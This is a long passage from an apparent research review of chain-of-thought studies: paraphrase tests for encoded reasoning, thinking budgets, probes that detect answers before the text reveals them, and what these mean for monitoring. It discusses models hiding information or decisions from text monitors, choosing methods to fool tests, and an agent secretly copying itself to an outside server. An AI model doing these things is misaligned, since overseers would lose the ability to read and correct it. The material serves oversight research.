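A further experiment shows a problem with using only maths questions. Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in traces with the ROT-13 cipher, which leaves digits unchanged. The untaught reader could still use the numbers to predict answers about as well as before, but it became much worse at detecting planted remarks that the model knew it was being evaluated. All three Claude tests scored maths answers, so a code that carried other information could be lost or preserved in the rewording without affecting the scores.

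### How far the test can be defended

Roger anticipated some of these objections. A paraphraser that always swapped numbered and bulleted lists would preserve any code based on list style, whereas one that used only bulleted lists, or chose at random, would erase it. He thought standardised formatting and random sampling must have broken at least a fifth of any link between the syntax and the later reasoning.

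From this Roger derived a rough upper limit on the benefit of encoded reasoning. If destroying a fifth of the code lowers the score by 1.4 points, destroying all of it should lower the score by about five times as much, or 7 points. That is small compared with the gain of more than 50 points from having a trace. By the same calculation, a 5-point gap in a future model would mean that encoded reasoning could contribute up to 25 points, and Roger said he would find such a gap very concerning.

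The calculation assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the damage. A code that repeated its message in several places could lose a fifth of its signals and still work perfectly. Roger also acknowledged that returns to reasoning may diminish, so a small amount of readable reasoning could account for most of the gain. The 7 points are therefore a reasonable estimate for a simple, fragile code, but not a limit for all codes.

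His better answer to the worry that the base model never learned the code was that the copy trained on original traces scored almost as well as the model that wrote them. If the original model's accuracy had depended on a code that the copy could not use, the copy should have scored much lower. A code was therefore unlikely to be essential for these maths problems, though the model could still have had one that duplicated its readable steps.

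Equal scores could also result from two effects that cancel out. *Shape of Thought* reports that paraphrasing human-written traces with a language model improved a model trained on them, and attributes the gain to the paraphrases being closer to the trained model's own style. In the Claude tests, a paraphrase could also be easier for the base model to learn than the original. A 3-point gain from easier text would then offset a 3-point loss from destroying a code in the original.

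Anthropic's conclusion is sound if it is limited to the claim that these models probably did not need a fragile code in their wording to do well at maths. The evidence against codes built from word choice is much weaker, and the evidence against traces carrying information unrelated to the maths is weaker still.

### When a paraphrase shortens the text

A paraphraser can also change the length of a trace. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) show how much this can matter in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, though their experiment aimed to pass on one model's skill at maths without its hidden traits.

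The researchers told the teacher, Qwen3-30B, to love a particular animal, such as owls. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on the teacher's maths solutions and chat replies after removing any that mentioned the animal, but Llama still picked up some of the preference. To try to block this, they had Llama reword parts of the data before training.

| Text that Llama reworded | Maths accuracy | Preference for the animal |
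|---|---:|---:|
| None | 77% | 34% |
| Questions only, outputs unchanged | 78% | 22% |
| Outputs, in chunks | 73% | 11% |
| Outputs, each in a single pass | 53% | 5% |

When Llama reworded a long solution in a single pass, the result was often much shorter than the original. To prevent this, the experimenters grouped paragraphs into chunks of roughly 1,400 characters and had Llama reword each chunk separately. With this change, the accuracy loss shrank from 24 points to 4.

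Most of the 24-point drop from single-pass rewording disappeared when the same model reworded the same solutions in smaller pieces. Someone who had run only the single-pass version as a test for encoded reasoning could have taken the drop as strong evidence of a code. Prasanna and colleagues think rewording overwrites some of the teacher's problem-solving habits and shortening makes this worse. The 20 points recovered are not a pure length effect, because a shortened solution can lose steps as well as tokens.

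The preference figures help check what rewording removes. The student learned the preference from text that never mentioned the animal, so the preference must have come from subtler features of the wording. Rewording in chunks reduced it to 11%, while another method in the study, which repeated a small set of examples many times, reduced it to 2%, so some of the signal probably survived the chunked rewording. This shows that information can pass through a paraphrase that looks adequate, although this signal isn't encoded reasoning, since the teacher did not need it to solve anything.

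In Roger's experiment, chunking instead made accuracy slightly worse. His chunked paraphrases were less consistent in style than his whole-trace ones. He also filtered only the whole-trace paraphrases by length, discarding any that were more than 25% shorter or longer than the original, which removed about a tenth of the traces.

### What a length-preserving test needs

A limit on total length helps, but it can miss a large change to part of a trace. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens, with 600 in equations and 400 in the sentences between them. A paraphraser that copies the equations and halves the sentences produces 800 tokens. The trace is only 20% shorter and passes Roger's filter, even though it has lost half of its prose. The experimenter therefore has to match the length of each passage, measured with the tested model's tokenizer.

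A paraphrase can match the original's count and still lose content, because the paraphraser can drop a step and make up the length with empty phrases. A separate check should confirm that every intermediate value and every change of approach appears in the new version, in the same order. It should also catch reversals of meaning, such as a pause to double-check that is rewritten as a statement that the result is wrong.

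Trace length matters most during the test, when the retrained models write their own traces. A model trained on paraphrases of the right length might still write shorter traces on new problems, or longer ones to compensate for a less familiar style. Comparing accuracy at similar trace lengths would show whether this affected the result. The comparison should be between traces for the same questions, because long traces tend to come from hard problems.

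If the paraphrases remain shorter despite these precautions, the experimenter can train a third model on the original traces, minus the steps that the paraphraser dropped. If this model did as badly as the one trained on paraphrases, the missing steps would explain the drop in performance. If it did clearly better, the change of wording would be responsible, either because it removed a code carried by the original wording or because the new style is harder to learn.

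Interpreting equal scores requires a different control, a model with a known code. An experimenter could train a model to store a value in its choice of list style, confirm that it uses the value, and put its traces through the same paraphraser and retraining. The score should then drop. Repeating this with codewords like "Sun" and "Moon" would show which kinds of code the paraphraser misses. Each control requires at least one more round of retraining, and Anthropic already found the basic comparison so demanding that it used earlier checkpoints instead of waiting for the final models.

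## Thinking budgets and early stopping

A paraphrasing test changes the wording of a trace and is meant to keep its length the same. With a token budget, the experimenter or developer controls how many tokens the model writes before answering, but the model still generates the wording.

### Ways to limit or extend a trace

The crudest budget is a hard cap on the number of tokens a model may generate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, warns that a reasoning model that reaches the cap before finishing its trace never writes an answer and scores zero. A low score under a hard cap may therefore only show how often the model reached the cap before answering.

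An experimenter can avoid this by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning once the model reaches its limit. The model then answers based on its reasoning so far. To extend a trace, the experimenter blocks that marker and adds a word such as "Wait" in its place, so the model keeps reasoning.

Developers can also build budgets into training by giving long traces a lower reward. Commercial models often offer users an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, but the "high" settings of two models may have little in common. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how much the methods behind these settings differ. Kimi K3's developers penalised traces that went over a budget for each problem. Inkling's developers trained it with a numerical effort value and a penalty per token. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its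 system prompt.

### Budget forcing in s1

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. They then controlled how long the model reasoned by forcing the end marker or adding "Wait", a method they call budget forcing. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and begins to end its reasoning. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

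The table shows accuracy when they extended the traces. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Times "Wait" was added | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50.0% | 26.7% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| One | 53.3% | 30.0% | 92.8% | 59.6% |
| Two | 53.3% | 33.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Four | 56.7% | 36.7% | 92.2% | 58.6% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the rise from 50.0% to 56.7% is two more correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues also warn that scores can change significantly between runs with identical settings, because a tiny numerical difference can alter one token and then everything after it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off by the sixth "Wait". Blocking the end marker too often could also send the model into repetitive loops.

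The added word may matter as well as the added length. Blocking the end-of-thinking marker twice without adding anything lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 90.2% on MATH-500 and from 57.6% to 55.1% on GPQA. With "Wait" added both times, the scores were 93.0% and 59.6%. Both conditions forced the model to keep writing, so the difference probably came from what it wrote next.

To study smaller budgets, they trained another version of the model on instructions such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens". The model mostly failed to follow these instructions, so they also tried forcibly ending its thinking. The table shows this model's results on AIME 2024.

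| Limit in the instruction | Tokens used, instruction only | Accuracy | Tokens used, forced ending | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 26.7% | 1,024 | 3.3% |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 30.0% | 2,048 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 33.3% | 4,031 | 33.3% |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 33.3% | 5,664 | 33.3% |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 40.0% | 6,330 | 40.0% |

When stopped at 1,024 tokens, the model failed seven of the eight problems it could otherwise solve, but stopping it at 2,048 did not reduce the total number solved. With the instruction alone, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 40.0% although the traces did not get longer, so either the instruction changed how the model reasoned or a difference of four problems can arise by chance.

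Limiting the trace also doesn't fully limit reasoning. A model version trained to count its steps wrote longer steps under a tighter limit, averaging 96 tokens per step with a limit of 16 steps and 56 with a limit of 256. Its answers were also longer under the tighter limit, at 1,111 tokens compared with 754, so some of the reasoning may have moved into the answer.

Asking for a shorter trace worked even less well. When asked to think briefly, the original model used 8,033 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 6,109 without the request, and its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. Wang and Reid point out that such prompts change the kind of traces a model writes as well as their length.

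### Where extra thinking starts to hurt

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) added "Wait" many more times, using three distilled reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. As the traces grew longer, accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its ordinary traces, which averaged 385 tokens, 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and 70.3% at 15,980.

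Ghosal and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to greater variety in the model's answers. After each "Wait", they sampled several answers and calculated their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM8K, the entropy rose from 0.23 with ordinary traces to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens.

They illustrate the idea with a simplified model in which the answers and the reward both follow bell curves. Let d be the distance between the centres of the two curves, and let s² be the sum of their variances. The expected reward is

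exp(−d² / 2s²) / (s√(2π)),

which is highest when s = d. Suppose that d is 3 and the reward curve has a variance of 1. Increasing the variance of the answers from 1 to 8 raises the expected reward from 0.030 to 0.081, and increasing it further to 100 lowers the reward to 0.038. The average answer is no better in any of these cases.

Ghosal and colleagues go too far in concluding that the early gains are largely an illusion. Their simplified model gives partial credit for close answers, but a maths answer is either right or wrong, and scattering guesses over many numbers would seldom hit the right one. Some of the five-point gain on GSM8K probably came from real corrections, like the recount of "raspberry". The later fall is also hard to interpret, because traces about 40 times their usual length, with "Wait" inserted repeatedly, are unlike anything the language model would write by itself.

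They also had the smallest model write several separate traces for each GSM8K question and took the most common answer. With about 16,000 tokens in total, this raised accuracy by 10.1 points over a single ordinary trace, whereas one extended trace of that length lowered it by 11.8 points. The effect of extra tokens therefore depends heavily on how the model uses them.

### Effort settings in 2026 models

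Effort settings are a more natural way to vary length, because developers train models to use them. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on AIME 2026, with ten attempts at each of the 30 problems. In the table, the highest effort level is "extra-high" for the GPT and Claude models and "max" for the others.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
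| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.0% | – | – | 86.3% | 90.7% |
| Inkling | 25.7% | 77.7% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 65.7% | – | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0% | 96.3% | – | 97.3% | 95.3% |

For most of these models, the first step up from no thinking helped far more than all the later steps combined. Terra gained 82 points from none to low and only seven more from low to extra-high. DeepSeek's two-point drop at the highest level could easily be noise, because its 95% intervals are several points wide.

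The "none" setting turns off the separate thinking stage, but the model could still write out its working in the reply, so the "none" column is not a no-trace baseline. Such working may be why Claude Sonnet 5 did better with thinking off than at low effort, both here and on GPQA (81.8% against 78.8%).

Higher reasoning effort does not always improve scores. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests models on large company data tasks. The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, but Qwen 3.8 Max scored 21.1 at low, 26.3 at medium and 24.4 at high. It was also the only model to run out of context (the total amount of text it can handle), which it did in 65 runs. Longer reasoning filled its context sooner, so this limit may explain part of the decline.

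On physical reasoning questions in *CaveBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol got 59.5%, 67.0% and 74.0% of six-event sequences right as its average reasoning rose from 472 to 1,218 and then 3,287 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 15.5% at the low setting to 21.5% at medium, then fell to 8.0% at high. It used only 9% more reasoning tokens at high than at medium, so length alone can hardly explain the fall. On *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of reliability, Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 82.2% at low to 87.1% at high.

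The benefit is also small when a model already does well. On the task of identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports a gain of 0.6 points for GPT-5.5, which scored 95.0% at low effort, and 7.3 points for GPT-5 Nano, which scored 77.0%.

Sun and colleagues found clear evidence that effort changes what a model does as well as how much it writes. They used 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro in which the project's history contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort, while its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the gain disappeared, and the model solved 59.1% of tasks at both levels.

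### When the answer becomes readable

An experimenter can look for the point in each trace where the model's answer settles, instead of setting a budget in advance. Truncation studies suggest that this often happens well before the end. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports almost no loss of accuracy when a model kept the first three-quarters of its trace. With only the first quarter, nearly half of the originally correct solutions remained correct. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing the last 26.8% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%, and removing 67.4% lowered it by 8.6 points.

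Truncation lowers accuracy partly through formatting errors that have little to do with reasoning. *ThinkLess* (2025) found that many answers given after an early stop were right but badly formatted, and that correcting the format recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) made truncation much less harmful by training models to give their full-trace answers after seeing only part of the trace.

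Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of finding a model's answer partway through its trace:

- An attention probe, a small classifier that combines the model's internal states across all the tokens so far, predicts the final answer.
- Forced answering cuts the trace and makes the model choose an option, as in the 2023 early answering test.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial trace and names the answer the text points to, or replies "N/A" if there isn't one yet.

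They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on a corrected version of MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, and on the harder GPQA Diamond. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were already quite accurate at the start of the trace, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. To measure this, they compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the trace. In the table, a value near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the other method found it. A high value means that the other method could find the answer earlier in the trace than the monitor could.

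| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's traces were much more performative on the easier questions. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS, which still showed a considerable gap on GPQA. Model size also mattered. On MMLU, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, while the probe for the full 671-billion-parameter R1 was accurate almost immediately.

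On a history question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2. It switched when R1 noted the difference between the versions, so the written reasoning and the internal answer changed together.

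Signs of reconsideration were also more common when the model was less certain. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations appeared in 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% of the steps in the others. But these signs did not reliably occur close to changes in the probe's prediction, and which came first varied between models and question sets.

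"Performative" is a strong word for some of this evidence. The monitor's instructions discourage it from working out the answer itself, so it will lag behind whenever a trace gives reasons before the conclusion, as careful writing often does. Forced answering at the start of the trace is the same as the no-trace baseline, so a high score there means the question was easy for the model. The results do show that a monitor reading only the text can miss a decision already present in the model's internal states.

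The probe's confidence can also determine when to stop the model's reasoning. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The accuracy figures use the probe's prediction as the answer, so they do not measure what the model would have answered.

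### Padding a truncated trace

Thinking budgets and truncation remove tokens and content together, so neither can show which loss lowered the accuracy. A truncate-and-pad control would help separate the two. Suppose a model scores 90% with full traces of 1,000 tokens and 60% when the experimenter stops each trace after 400. If adding 600 filler tokens to the shortened traces before asking for the answer raises accuracy to 64%, restoring the length has recovered 4 of the 30 lost points, and the other 26 depend on the missing content.

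The filler itself must not lower accuracy. Baherwani and colleagues found kinds of filler that brought one model's accuracy close to zero, which would make the missing content look far more important than it was. An experimenter should therefore try several kinds and check that each leaves accuracy unchanged when added after a full trace. The experimenter must also cut the trace before the answer appears in it, since the model could otherwise copy that answer.

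Even harmless padding restores only part of what the missing tokens provided, because filler adds no serial depth. The control would therefore count the lost serial work as part of the content effect. This is reasonable for oversight, because that work passes through written text that a monitor can see. However, the 4 points are not the whole benefit of being able to write more.

Muennighoff, Ghosal, Boppana and their colleagues all asked for the answer directly after the cut, without padding. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) comes closer to separating content from length. It replaces everything between the reasoning markers with padding of the same length, which keeps the number of positions fixed, then recalculates the probability of the model's decision. But because it removes the whole trace, it can't show what the later part added to the earlier part.

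*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes forcing an answer after the first, middle, last or a random part of a trace, using the same share of the trace each time. Differences between these conditions would come mainly from content, although a middle passage may also confuse the model because it starts abruptly. *Understanding LLM Failures* proposes comparing an immediate answer with answers after four kinds of trace: the model's own, a correct one from elsewhere, one with a small error and an irrelevant one of matching length. A truncated and padded trace would be worth adding because it keeps some of the model's own reasoning while holding the length fixed.

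## The same plan in fewer or more words

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, concluded that longer reasoning improves a model's answers even when it contains mistakes. They lengthened the worked examples in the prompt by adding steps such as rereading the question, summarising progress, writing an equation and checking the answer. On GSM8K, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 65.8% to 78.8%. They then put one error into each example. For instance, in a problem where Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38, the altered solution includes the equation 10 + 8 = 48. Such errors hardly affected accuracy on arithmetic problems but often reduced it more on coin-flip puzzles.

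The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The false equation still ends in the right total, and the next sentence of the example gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48. Only the examples contained errors, so the model could copy their form and still do correct arithmetic on the new question. Similarly, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that examples with invalid logic worked nearly as well as valid ones. Two of the added steps, writing an equation and checking the answer, are also useful, so the longer examples taught the model more than to write at length.

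Wang and Reid tested the claim on the traces that models use to answer. They compared long and short traces with the same reasoning, first using naturally occurring pairs and then pairs made by rewriting.

### Pairing solutions that share a plan

In the first design, 25 models answered each question many times. Wang and Reid paired two of a model's solutions when they followed the same plan and one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, then compared their accuracy. Unlike budget forcing, this method doesn't interfere with how the model writes either trace.

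Pairing attempts by plan deals with a bias in simpler comparisons. Suppose a model usually solves a problem by factorising, in 300 tokens. Sometimes it starts with a bad substitution and then switches to another method. These attempts take 1,200 tokens and often fail. The bad start causes both the extra tokens and the lower accuracy. In one of Wang and Reid's models, this kind of difficulty produced a correlation of −0.252 between length and correctness.

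The raw association between longer traces and errors can be strong. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 solutions to each competition problem. For one 49-billion-parameter model, the shortest solution to each problem was right 63.4% of the time and the longest 28.9%. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, found that the share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted errors more consistently than length did. Deleting abandoned attempts from unsuccessful traces also raised accuracy, so these attempts seem to cause some of the errors.

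Most of the penalty for length disappeared when Wang and Reid compared only traces with the same plan. For reasoning models trained independently of DeepSeek-R1, such as Phi-4, Magistral and gpt-oss, the longer trace was 0.5 percentage points less accurate. For the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from R1's traces, it was 1.9 points more accurate. Only pairs in which one trace is right and the other wrong affect these figures. In 1,000 pairs, a gain of 1.9 points could mean that only the longer trace was right in 60 pairs and only the shorter one in 41.

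The result for the distilled models is less secure for any single model. The results for two of the five were no longer statistically significant when Wang and Reid used a grader that accepts different ways of writing the same formula. Most of the evidence comes from MATH-500, where a language model's judgement was the only check that two plans matched. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated that judgement on 6,065 pairs, the gain for the distilled models rose to 3.2 points and the difference for the independent models stayed near zero.

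Some of the bias may remain even in matched pairs. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that longer traces were more likely to end in wrong answers, even after they adjusted for problem difficulty. They link this to words such as "maybe" and "wait", which tend to appear where the text could continue in several ways. The model can be less certain in one of two traces that share a plan, so a difference near zero could combine a small benefit from length with a small penalty from uncertainty.

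The pairing also excludes cases where longer reasoning could help a model switch from a failed approach to a better one. A trace that switches no longer has the same plan as a short trace that stuck with the first approach. The comparison therefore measures the value of more words within a plan, and has little bearing on the value of a larger thinking budget.

### Checking and restating

Wang and Reid then did a blind analysis of the extra text in the longer traces. Extra checking was associated with wins for the longer trace, but extra restatement was not.

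*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in eight traces per question from Qwen3-4B. On the same MATH-500 question, traces in which the model corrected itself were right 27 percentage points more often than traces in which it didn't. For expressing doubt, the difference was less than one point. These are associations, and the language model that labelled the traces could see the correct answer, which may have influenced its labels.

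Most checks change nothing. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer. The models' next answer was the same more than 90% of the time. This later text took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that 85–95% of rechecks confirmed earlier work. But a check that finds a mistake can be valuable. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), 64% of steps were correct before the model explicitly corrected them and 84% afterwards. A few successful checks could therefore account for a gain of about two points.

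Whether that gain counts as a content effect depends partly on how content is defined. Suppose one trace calculates 14 − 5 = 9, and a longer one then adds 9 + 5 = 14 to confirm it. If content means the plan, both traces have the same content and any improvement is a length effect. If content means every calculation, the pair doesn't hold content fixed, because the longer trace has one more calculation. Wang and Reid use the first definition to form their pairs and something closer to the second when they attribute the gain to content.

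Their finding that restatement doesn't help is less affected by this problem, since repeating a sentence adds no reasoning under either definition. But the finding depends on separating restatement from checking. Feng and colleagues grouped both as "review" and found that, for most models, more review correlated with lower accuracy on the same question. A benefit from checking could easily go unnoticed when the two are counted together.

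### One calculation, two rewrites

The second design controls the content more strictly. Wang and Reid took a solution written by the tested model and had either that model or Qwen3-32B rewrite it at different lengths. They then compared the rewrites' computation graphs, which record each value in a solution and the earlier values that produced it. Two rewrites are equivalent if they combine the same numbers with the same operations and reach the same intermediate values.

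In one problem, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8 more, gives away 5 and doubles what is left. The concise rewrite is three equations:

6 + 8 = 14
14 − 5 = 9
9 × 2 = 18

The verbose rewrite describes the same operations in four sentences, from the boy's six toys and the eight more he acquires to the final doubling. In both versions, the steps are 6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 5 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18.

Wang and Reid then replaced the numbers in each rewrite with a placeholder so that the model couldn't copy the result. They gave the model the original question, with its numbers intact, followed by one of the rewrites, and had it complete the sentence "The answer is". The model therefore had to redo the arithmetic with the rewrite as a guide.

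They ran this test with four models on eight question sets, checking equivalence both with a program that compared the graphs and with a language model acting as judge. The table shows how much more accurate each model was on GSM8K with the verbose rewrite.

| Model | Rewrites accepted by the program | Rewrites accepted by the judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo-2-7B | +6.9 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.3 | +1.4 |
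| Qwen3-30B | +2.1 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.1 | 0.0 |

The two methods disagree because they accept different rewrites. The program accepted 28.8% of Qwen3-32B's concise rewrites on GSM8K but only 12.9% of its verbose ones. The judge accepted verbose rewrites more often than concise ones. When Wang and Reid kept only the rewrites that both methods accepted, the typical effect shrank by about half.

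Wang and Reid describe the usual gain as 1 to 4 points, which may be too high. Under the judge, the average gain across the 20 combinations of model and maths set is 0.9 points, and in 11 of the 20 the verbose rewrite gained less than one point or did worse. Results outside maths varied much more. Verbose rewrites raised OLMo's accuracy by 27.6 points on joining the last letters of words, but lowered Qwen3-30B's by 20.6 points on coin flips.

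An earlier version of the paper suggests one reason extra words can help or harm. Wang and Reid used quiz questions that reveal their clues gradually. They found that naming a person or thing in the trace made it at least 160,000 times more probable as the answer, but didn't make competing answers correspondingly less likely. A wordier trace has more chances to mention both right and wrong answers.

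The advantage of verbose rewrites grew when Wang and Reid applied a stricter form of redaction to every number. Across four maths sets, the median gain was 3.24 times as large as before. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the gain rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. They take this as evidence that the structure of the prose helps, since neither version contained numbers to copy.

But hiding the numbers leaves the verbose rewrite with more information about the solution, even though the two versions had the same computation graph before redaction. In the toy problem, the concise rewrite loses the 2 from its last equation, while the verbose rewrite keeps the word "doubled". The verbose rewrite also still mentions buying toys and giving them away, which shows where each number in the question belongs. The 3.24-fold increase is therefore better evidence for a content effect than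 for a benefit from wordiness. Wang and Reid treat the comparison as a stress test because text full of placeholders is so unusual.

Rewriting also makes the model continue from text it wouldn't have written, a problem the natural pairs avoid. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models were more certain about each next word when reading their own replies than when reading another model's replies to the same question. The difference grew with model size and was essentially absent at about two billion parameters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into traces in which a model was deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten or borrowed sentences usually had much less effect on the decision than sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point. The rewrites could therefore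 understate how much the model would gain from its own wording.

In Wang and Reid's tests, the benefit of verbose rewrites depended on which model wrote them. OLMo gained 0.6 points on GSM8K from its own verbose rewrites and 4.1 from Qwen3-32B's. Wang and Reid attribute part of the benefit to better prose, but Qwen3-32B's verbose rewrites were typically 17–45% longer than the tested models' own, so quality and length varied together.

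### Padding a concise trace

In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid had Qwen3-32B write out the reference solutions to GSM8K problems at four lengths, averaging from 19 to 285 words. They cut each trace before its final step. They also padded the concise trace to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The closest comparison is the version with about 139 words of reasoning.

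| Model | Gain from padding the concise trace | Further gain from reasoning of similar length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Padding recovered about a sixth of the benefit of the longer reasoning for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B, and none for the last three models. It had seemed possible that filler helps only in combination with written reasoning, but here the models already had a solution to work with and padding still added little. The padding may also have distracted some models, which would hide a small benefit of the extra positions.

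The gains from longer reasoning are harder to interpret. Mistral-7B improved by almost 30 points when it read 139 words instead of 19, far more than in the main rewriting test. But Wang and Reid didn't filter these rewrites for equivalence, so Qwen3-32B could have added explanations that the concise version lacked, which would help a weak model most.

Correctness also mattered, contrary to the claim about mistaken steps. Replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, the models were 9 to 34 points less accurate with a trace containing an error than with no trace.

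A similar comparison in image generation also suggests that content matters more than length. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.88 with no reasoning, 0.83 with filler as long as its own reasoning, and 1.27 with its own reasoning, which averaged 131 words. With a one-sentence description of what to draw, written by a smaller language model, it scored nearly as high, at 1.24.

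### Computation already done

Wang and Reid acknowledge that these comparisons can't put a lower limit on how much extra computation helps. Both traces in a natural pair may already be long enough to provide all the extra computation the model can use. If a model can use only 200 extra positions, a 600-token trace will do no better than a 400-token one, however much the first 200 tokens helped. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler can still raise accuracy when there is no trace.

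Wang and Reid also compressed a model's own traces from about 300 words to 27, keeping the same computation graph, and found no detectable loss of accuracy on 300 problems. This comes close to filling the missing cell in the two-by-two example, the same reasoning in few words. It fits with *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, 2025), which found that each question has a minimum number of tokens a model needs to solve it. Cutting words therefore does little harm until the trace falls below that minimum.

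But the model worked out the results in the 27-word trace while writing 300 words. The test shows that the model can use those results in a much shorter form, not that it could have found them in 27 words.

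## What the results mean for monitoring a model's reasoning

Wang and Reid's 27-word traces contained what the model needed to reach its answer, but a monitor may need other information. If a model picks a method because it will fool a test, it can reach its answer without stating that reason in the trace. The experiments so far measure how a trace affects the answer. CoT monitoring depends on that and also on whether the trace contains what the monitor is looking for.

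### Four premises

Korbak and colleagues argue that the most dangerous things an AI system could do are probably also hard to do without writing. Suppose an agent set out to copy itself to an outside server unnoticed. It would have to find the files, choose a route and get past the security checks, with each step depending on earlier ones. If it can't do this without writing the steps down, a monitor can read the plan. The argument has four premises:

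1. Hard tasks need more steps in sequence than one forward pass allows.
2. Those steps pass through the trace.
3. The words in the trace keep their ordinary meaning.
4. What the monitor is looking for is among them.

The no-trace baseline and the matched-length filler condition both test whether a task needs written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 solved far more of Greenblatt's competition problems with a trace than with filler, so it needed written steps for many of them. Limits on opaque serial depth suggest that some tasks will need written steps as long as the architecture stays the same. But Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. An agent with wide permissions could do a lot of damage with one short command.

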